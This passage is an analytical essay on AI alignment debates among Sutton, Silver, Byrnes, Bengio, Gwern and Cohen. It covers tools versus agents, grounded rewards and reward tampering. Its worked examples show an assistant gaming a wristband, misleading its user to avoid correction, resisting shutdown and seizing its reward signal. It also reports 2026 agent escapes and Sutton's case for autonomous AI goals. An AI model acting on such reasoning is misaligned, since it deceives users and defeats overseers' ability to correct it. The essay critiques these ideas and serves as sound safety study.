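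The method also suits some kinds of learning better than others. A robot learning to handle a pipette has to make many small corrections every second, too many for people to approve one by one. For skills like that, I think Sutton is right that the learner must do the acting. It matters much less who runs the experiment when learning how a drug works, because a drug trial is slow and its result fits in a table.

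### Whether agents will outcompete tools

Gwern Branwen replied to Karnofsky that even if tools are possible, people won't be content with them. A driver using Google Maps wants to arrive without driving, and a trader wants the profit more than the advice. People also slow decisions down. If human checks take up half the time a trading program needs for a decision, no improvement to the program can make it more than twice as fast. People may even make the results worse. In chess tournaments that allowed players to use computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. Later the human partners left most of the play to the program and helped by choosing among its suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

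This argument is stronger when approval takes up more of the total time. If a laboratory test takes fourteen days and approval takes one, removing the approval saves about 7% of the time. If a software test takes one minute and a programmer takes nine minutes to approve each change, removing the approval makes the work ten times as fast.

Gwern's other argument is that agency can make a system more intelligent. A system learns more from the same resources if it can choose which examples to study, how long to think and what to measure next. Suppose a laboratory has 100 rats for comparing two doses, and the standard deviation of results is three times as large at the higher dose as at the lower one. Giving 75 rats the higher dose and 25 the lower one estimates the difference with a fifth less variance than an even split. Gwern reports that gains of 50% or more are possible. He adds that an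 agent can always refrain from acting, so it should do at least as well as any tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. This compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, though, so it is rather weak evidence about what engineers can build on the same budget.

Bengio and colleagues accept much of this. They allow a Scientist AI system to search databases, run programs and learn which of these to use, as long as success means better predictions and not some effect on the world. Gwern counts choosing the best experiment as a form of agency and Bengio and colleagues don't, so on this point they disagree mainly about what "agency" means. Their restriction does slow learning from an answer's bad results. The predictor can learn of them only in a later training run, as one more observation in a larger dataset, while Sutton's agent would learn from them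 at once.

The evidence so far supports Gwern's economic argument and counts against Karnofsky's expectation that tools would be the default. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, rates models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" (March 2025) found that this length was about an hour for the best model and had been doubling about every seven months, and it has kept growing since. People can therefore hand over jobs that would take an expert several hours or more, and developers are eager to sell them agents that do so. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that users want agents and that the business case is plain.

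METR's figures are much weaker evidence that acting makes a system more intelligent. METR tested agents but did not compare them with tools built with the same computing power. These agents are also LLMs that first learned from a vast amount of text they did not choose. Gwern himself calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", though the least bad way to learn to control something complex. That remark and the current evidence are both consistent with a system that gets most of its knowledge from a predictor and learns to use it through a smaller amount of reinforcement learning.

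### When answers turn into actions

The forum post *Tools want to become agents* argues that an AI that only gives advice may still recommend being made into an agent. Suppose a hospital asks such an AI for the best plan to shorten its waiting list with the staff and equipment it has. The AI is also one of the hospital's resources, possibly the most capable one, so the best plan may well be to connect it to the booking system and let it manage the waiting list. The AI could give this advice without wanting power, and the advice may be correct.

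Scientist AI avoids part of the problem because it estimates how likely each plan is to work without pursuing any of them. But Bengio and colleagues concede that the danger could return if someone asks it for plans, since picking out those most likely to succeed is close to maximising a reward. They suggest asking the system what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer, and having a second copy check whether releasing the answer could do harm. They also admit that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next, doing it and reporting the result. They think preventing this would take laws and security as well as technical safeguards.

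In chess, it takes little work to turn a predictor into a goal-seeking agent. Suppose a network has learned from past games to estimate the probability that White will win from any position. The network has no goal of helping either side win. A short program could use it to estimate this probability after each of White's legal moves, then play the move with the highest probability. Together, the program and the network would play to win. If the programmer changed "highest" to "lowest", the same network would help White lose.

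The network's estimate is in effect a value function for a player whose reward is 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Scientist AI therefore has no built-in value function, but it can estimate one for whatever goal the questioner has in mind, and a few lines of code can turn that estimate into a policy. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and want any such goals to be in the surrounding code, where people can read and audit them, instead of hidden in the network's weights. That seems a real advantage, since an instruction to choose the highest estimate is easy to find in a short program. However, their theorem covers only the predictor, and LawZero says the safety of agents built on top of it is still being researched.

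A predictor can also affect the world without anyone carrying out its advice, because people act on its forecasts. If Scientist AI forecasts a 5% chance that a bank will fail, customers leave their money where it is and the bank probably survives. If it forecasts 90%, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank probably fails. Either forecast could be accurate once people have heard it. A system whose training rewarded accuracy after release might therefore learn to make forecasts that make the world easier to predict. Consequence invariance removes that incentive, but someone still has to decide which forecast to release. Bengio and his co-authors leave the choice to the surrounding code, under explicit rules such as choosing the forecast that leads to less harm. The system as a whole then has a preference chosen by a person.

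Suppose Scientist AI worked as planned and discovered how the blood-pressure drug acts. Bengio would call it intelligent because it had acquired knowledge and used it. Sutton could say it was merely a good model, and that the intelligence belonged to the researchers whose goals it served. They could agree on everything the system had done and would do next, so this part of their dispute is about the word "intelligence". The other part is about whether a predictor that learns from records, with people or simple programs acting for it, can be as capable as an agent that acts and learns at every step. The predictor may well be as capable in drug research, where each experiment takes weeks, but not in robotics, where the useful evidence comes from the robot's own movements. To find out, researchers would have to compare the two kinds of system with the same computing power and laboratory budget.

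## The risks critics see in goal-seeking agents, and Sutton's answers

A reward for chess is easy to write down because the rules settle who has won. A general assistant has no such rules, and a badly chosen reward could make a capable agent dangerous. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, proposed a way to choose the reward.

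### Rewards from measured outcomes

Developers often train LLMs on the judgements of raters, who score an answer before anyone has acted on it. For example, an expert may approve a cake recipe that nobody has baked. Silver and Sutton think relying on these judgements prevents an agent from discovering anything its raters fail to appreciate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened after the agent acted, such as exam results, carbon dioxide levels or the strength of a new material. A person's report can also be grounded if it describes the result, such as whether the cake tasted good.

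In their proposal, the user states a goal in ordinary words, such as "improve my fitness". A neural network turns this into a reward by combining measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps, and the reward trains the agent. From time to time the user reports how satisfied she is, and the network adjusts the combination in response. The user assigns the goal and can revise it, so the agent's goal isn't autonomous.

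Silver and Sutton expect some safety benefits from agents that keep learning. Such an agent can adapt when hardware fails or a pandemic changes how people live, and it can notice that it is upsetting people and stop. People can also correct a bad reward by trial and error, so they could change the reward of an agent that makes paperclips before it used up the Earth's resources. Experiments in the physical world may also slow down an AI that is improving itself, because they take time. But Silver and Sutton accept that people will have fewer chances to intervene when an agent acts alone for months, that systems which don't reason in human ways may be harder to interpret, and that correcting the reward brings "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

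The ability to adapt can make an agent less safe as well as safer. An agent that can learn to work around a broken sensor could use the same skill to work around an off switch.

Steven Byrnes (2025) argued in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the proposal would fail. Byrnes works full-time on making reinforcement learning agents safe, and like Sutton, he expects the most powerful AI to come from reinforcement learning rather than from LLMs. But he thinks nobody, himself included, yet knows of a reward that would make such an agent safe.

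### A health assistant that scores well

Suppose a health assistant's daily reward is one point for every thousand steps and one for every hour of sleep that its user's wristband records. The user, Maria, walks 5,000 steps and sleeps six hours, which earns 11 points. Good coaching would get her to 7,000 steps and seven hours, for 14 points. But the wristband counts arm movements as steps and lying still as sleep. If the assistant persuades Maria to wear it while kneading dough and to read in bed for two hours, the wristband records 12,000 steps and eight hours of sleep. The assistant then earns 20 points, although Maria is no fitter.

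Researchers call this specification gaming. In Byrnes's own, more extreme examples, the agent attaches the tracker to a paint shaker, drugs the user so she sleeps longer, or forces her to exercise and give good feedback. Those would take far more power than a phone app has, but the wristband trick takes only persuasion and some trial and error.

At first, Maria is pleased to see her numbers rise, and her satisfaction reinforces the reward network's faulty formula. Then a doctor tells her that she is no fitter, and she complains to the assistant. The network responds by giving less weight to steps and more to her resting heart rate. Silver and Sutton have this kind of correction in mind, and it would probably work with a simple assistant.

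A more capable assistant could foresee the correction. Suppose it discounts rewards by γ = 0.99 a day, and that it can earn 20 points a day under the old formula but only 14 under the new one. Its future rewards are worth 20/(1 − 0.99) = 2,000 points if the formula stays and 1,400 if it changes. If reminding Maria about her check-up would lead to the change, the assistant would lose 600 points by reminding her. It would earn more by saying nothing, or by telling her that someone with such good numbers can skip the check-up, even though nobody has given it the goal of deceiving her.

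Correction can also come too late. Byrnes points out that an agent uses its value function to choose a plan and gets the reward only after it carries out the plan. If the value function was wrong, the reward usually corrects it for next time. But if the plan was to copy itself to another computer or edit its own reward function, people may not get another chance. Byrnes compares this to how many people refuse an addictive drug that they know would feel good, because they judge the plan by what they value now. Some people with alcoholism even take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, in effect editing their own reward.

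Byrnes accepts that engineers fix bad rewards all the time by switching the agent off, changing the reward and training it again. He expects this to keep working, and to keep making money, until agents plan well enough to treat the engineers as an obstacle, and then to fail suddenly. He gives no estimate of how capable an agent would have to be. He also says that every reward the network could choose would be dangerous, and calls the choices a "100-dimensional snake pit", but he supports this with examples rather than a proof. Even if a safe reward existed, Silver and Sutton would still need the user's satisfaction to lead the network to it, and the agent can influence her satisfaction.

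Byrnes agrees that a shorter horizon would remove some of the danger. An assistant that counted only the next hour's reward would gain nothing by preventing a check-up next month. But it also couldn't plan a year of training, and long-term planning is one of the main attractions of Silver and Sutton's design.

Byrnes also thinks that giving up imitation removes a safeguard. Most people have social drives that make them care about others for their own sake, and LLMs pick up much of the resulting behaviour from human text. Byrnes considers this reliance on human examples, which Sutton sees as the great weakness of LLMs, the main reason they behave decently. An agent that learned only from measured rewards would have neither social drives nor human examples, so it might be kind only when kindness increased its reward. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes again predicted that such agents would be callous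 unless researchers make a conceptual breakthrough. He thinks a suitable reward probably exists, since something in the human brain makes friendship and fairness feel rewarding, but nobody knows how that part of the brain works.

### Why different goals lead to the same subgoals

Suppose now that Maria's assistant coaches her honestly and earns 14 points a day, but that each day there is a 1% chance that she will switch it off for good. Once it is off, it earns nothing. The value of its present situation is

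14/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 704 points

Without the risk of being switched off, the value would be 1,400 points, about twice as much. The ratio doesn't depend on the 14 points or what they measure, so a mail robot or a paperclip factory with the same discount and 1% risk would also nearly double its value by making sure nobody could switch it off.

Many different goals give an agent reason to keep running and to gain resources, which safety researchers call instrumental convergence. An agent with more money can still do everything it could do before, so its best plan cannot be worse and is often better. In Byrnes's example, a user asks an agent to help her learn Spanish over five years. The agent might make copies of itself to earn or steal money around the world, because the money could pay for tutors, research on teaching Spanish or a bribe to the examiner.

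The agent would set itself the subgoals of staying switched on and getting rich because they would help it achieve a goal that a person assigned. The danger therefore doesn't depend on anyone giving AI autonomous goals.

The calculation has limits, though. A robot that loses a point for every second it spends in a maze would do best to let someone switch it off at once, if that ended the losses. The calculation also applies only if an agent knows about the switch and can affect it. If Maria deletes any assistant that argues about being switched off, an assistant that knows this will not argue, at least while she can delete it.

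### Taking control of the reward

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would interfere with the way people deliver its reward. The agent has to infer its goal from its observations, and two explanations always fit them. Maria's assistant might conclude that its reward depends on what she does, or only on the number that reaches its memory. So far, both explanations have predicted the same rewards. The assistant can test them by writing a high number into its memory while Maria does nothing different. No observation can refute the second explanation, because the reward always reaches the assistant as that number.

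The assistant could expect to gain far more from the test than it would lose. Suppose it gives this explanation a 10% chance of being right, and could then secure 100 points a day instead of 14. The gain would be 86/(1 − 0.99) = 8,600 points if the explanation were right, or 860 on average. Giving up a whole day's reward for the test would lose only 14. If the test succeeded, the assistant's best plan would be to keep control of the number and stop people from taking it back. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and his co-authors concluded that such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food.

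The argument rests on six assumptions:

- The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person does.
- It weighs the costs and benefits of finding out more, and acts rationally on the result.
- It does not start with a strong bias against the idea that its goal is the reward signal itself.
- It can test this idea cheaply.
- If nobody can give a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough actions open to it can probably do it.
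- A sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

Much of the dispute is about whether trained agents would think about the reward signal at all. In the comments on his post, Byrnes wrote that agents tend to want the things that have come just before a reward. An agent that gets its reward when someone presses a red button would want the button pressed, and might seize it, but wouldn't necessarily break open the wall to get at the wire. A commenter replied that a slightly smarter agent would look further along the wire. Byrnes answered that a person can understand exactly how cocaine works without wanting any. One argument for the view of Cohen and his co-authors is that an agent that has to master unfamiliar games in a few dozen tries can hardly succeed without considering where the points come from. But Byrnes has reason to worry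 either way, because an agent that seized the button would be no safer for people than one that went for the wire.

The bias against the reward signal probably depends on the agent's experience. If it has seen only chess positions, "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler explanation than one that includes a computer and its memory. An assistant that knows about computers has less reason to favour that explanation. The assumption that an agent loses little by running a test fails when the agent has a short horizon, since even one lost day would matter to it. Cohen and colleagues discuss short horizons and imitation as possible remedies, though they have concerns about both. Sutton would have to give up much of what he values in an agent to use either.

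Another remedy changes how the agent plans. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which Hutter wrote with Tom Everitt and others, describes designs in which tampering does not help the agent reach its goal. For example, an agent can score every plan by its current reward function. It then gains nothing by replacing that function with one that always gives the maximum reward. However, the agent may have a reason to stop people from changing the function, unless it plans as if the function will never change. Maria's wristband would still mislead it, because in that case the function works properly but receives bad data.

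In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments. Companies build such agents on LLMs, which Sutton says don't have goals. So an AI can get past the limits people set for it without being the kind of agent Sutton wants to build, and his view that LLMs lack goals is no reason to think LLM agents are safe. The incidents are weaker evidence for what Byrnes and Cohen predict, because an agent may leave a test environment to finish its assigned task quickly rather than to protect its reward or avoid shutdown. The incidents also don't show whether Sutton's agents, which would keep learning from any limits they got past, would be easier or harder to contain.

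### Tools or citizens

Silver and Sutton's proposal lets users control an agent's goals, but Sutton has also argued for autonomous goals on moral and political grounds. He did so at a 2023 session in Toronto that Mohammad Rashidujjaman Rifat summarised for the Schwartz Reisman Institute (Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*). Sutton thought it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and asked who would have the authority to define them. He suggested that people might treat some AIs as citizens rather than tools, and said it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves. He excluded some systems, such as self-driving cars, from this freedom. He also expects AI to succeed humanity, and in the abstract of a talk he called it the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" (Sutton, in *The future of AI*).

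The exception for cars needs a reason. A self-driving car pursues a goal, so it has some intelligence by the definition Sutton took from McCarthy. If it is not a candidate for citizenship, an AI must qualify by something other than intelligence, perhaps the ability to suffer or to have a life that can go well or badly. The definition doesn't mention either. A person who lives with a thermostat sees it as having a goal, but she doesn't wrong it by turning it down.

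Slavery is wrong because enslaved people have interests, which their owners override. If an AI had such interests, people could wrong it in the same way. Sutton is not alone in worrying about this. On The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, Emmett Shear and Séb Krier debated whether today's methods of control could drift toward something like slavery. But designers largely decide what a system's reward is, so an AI that served people might not be giving up anything it wanted. Some people will find manufacturing willing servants even worse. They may conclude that nobody should build such a being, which Sutton does not recommend.

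A being with moral standing may still be subject to some control. Parents do not own their children, but they stop them from running into the road. Sutton's plans for a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing are somewhat similar. In an interview for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (Jin, 2026), he described treating robots as individuals with the potential to grow, and raising them until they could join human society and serve it. People would choose the aim of service, at least at the start.

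### Cooperation between unequals

Sutton's political argument starts from the observation that people mostly find ways to live together, even though they have different goals and nobody makes them all want the same things. He calls this decentralised cooperation and thinks AIs with their own goals could take part in it. At the Toronto session, he added that the AIs' values would not have to match ours perfectly.

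Critics answer that people cooperate partly because they have roughly equal power. Suppose a group can gain 5 by trading with its neighbours, or it can try to seize their land, which would gain it 20 if it succeeded and lose it 30 if it failed. With even odds, an attack loses 5 on average, so trade is better. With a 99% chance of success, an attack gains 19.5 on average, so a group that cared only about its own gain would attack. Laws and courts can change this calculation only if whoever enforces them is stronger than the attacker.

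Byrnes gives the example of Europeans who could have profited from peaceful trade with Native Americans, but profited more by killing or enslaving them and taking what they had. Many Native Americans helped the newcomers or made alliances with them, and the Europeans later broke the treaties. Sutton might reply that there will be many AIs keeping one another in check. That would protect people only if the AIs had some reason to include them, and rivalry among the European powers did not prevent the conquest of the Americas.

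People also need many of the same things, such as breathable air, so almost everyone benefits from limits on pollution. Byrnes notes that AIs that don't breathe could do without those limits. He accepts that the strong sometimes treat the weak well because they like having them around, which is why working adults don't take everything their pets and retired parents have. He thinks an AI could feel the same about people, but only if its designers worked out how to make it care. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026), published through Google DeepMind, raises a related problem. It argues that developers usually design agents to treat the world as a fixed source of feedback, whereas other people and systems change in response to what an agent does. Sutton's agents would at least keep learning as the people and systems around them changed, but an agent can learn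 how others will react and still exploit them.

Sutton has also asked why people fear AIs that "don't even exist yet". Byrnes replies that Sutton himself, in his paper with Silver, predicts future agents' abilities by thinking about their algorithms, and that people can predict the agents' motives in the same way.

At the Toronto session, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google offered Sutton some support, saying there were "virtually zero instances" in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. He thought talk of AI wiping people out relied too much on seeing intelligence as a matter of dominance. Rifat reports that Sutton agreed and said he was looking for approaches that avoid dominance. The European conquerors had better weapons and carried deadly diseases but were not smarter than the people they conquered, so the conquests don't contradict Agüera y Arcas's claim. They do show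 the harm that a large difference in power can lead to, which is what worries the critics.

The claim is also less convincing when applied to other species. European explorers found Steller's sea cow, a huge relative of the manatee, in 1741, and hunters had killed the last of them by about 1768. The hunters wanted meat and weren't trying to exterminate the species. Cohen's agent would be dangerous in much the same way, because it would take the energy people need without wishing to harm them. The historical record is short in any case, because only one species has ever built a technological civilisation.

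### Safety rules and central control

At a conference in Edmonton in May 2025, Sutton described pauses in AI development, safety requirements and limits on computing power as examples of centralised control driven by fear. He compared them to speech restrictions and tariffs (Hemmadi, 2025, *Sutton warns of risk of ‘centralized control of AI’*). He has also called AI development an "unalloyed good" (NUS News, *Experience beats knowledge*), and he told Jin that openness about advanced research can reduce the risk of misuse.

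Part of this concern is reasonable. Somebody has to enforce a limit on computing power, and if only a few approved companies can train large systems, those companies and their regulators will gain a great deal of power. But the three measures differ in this respect. A rule requiring every developer to test its agents before release leaves thousands of developers free to build different things, just as architects can design different buildings under the same fire code. Fear is a poor guide only if the danger is imaginary, so Sutton still needs to answer the technical arguments of Byrnes and Cohen.

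Byrnes reads Sutton as seeing only two options, building superintelligence as fast as possible or preventing it forever through a global dictatorship. Byrnes calls this a false dichotomy, because people could also build it later, after working out how to make it treat them well. Bengio's Scientist AI is another option, because it would let research continue without giving the system goals.

Sutton's argument also does not show why decentralisation requires AIs with autonomous goals. Suppose a thousand clinics each run their own health assistant, choose its reward and can switch it off. No central authority controls the assistants, and the clinics can cooperate or compete as they like. Giving the assistants ultimate aims that no clinic could override would take power away from the clinics without spreading it among more people, and Sutton would have to defend that on moral grounds.
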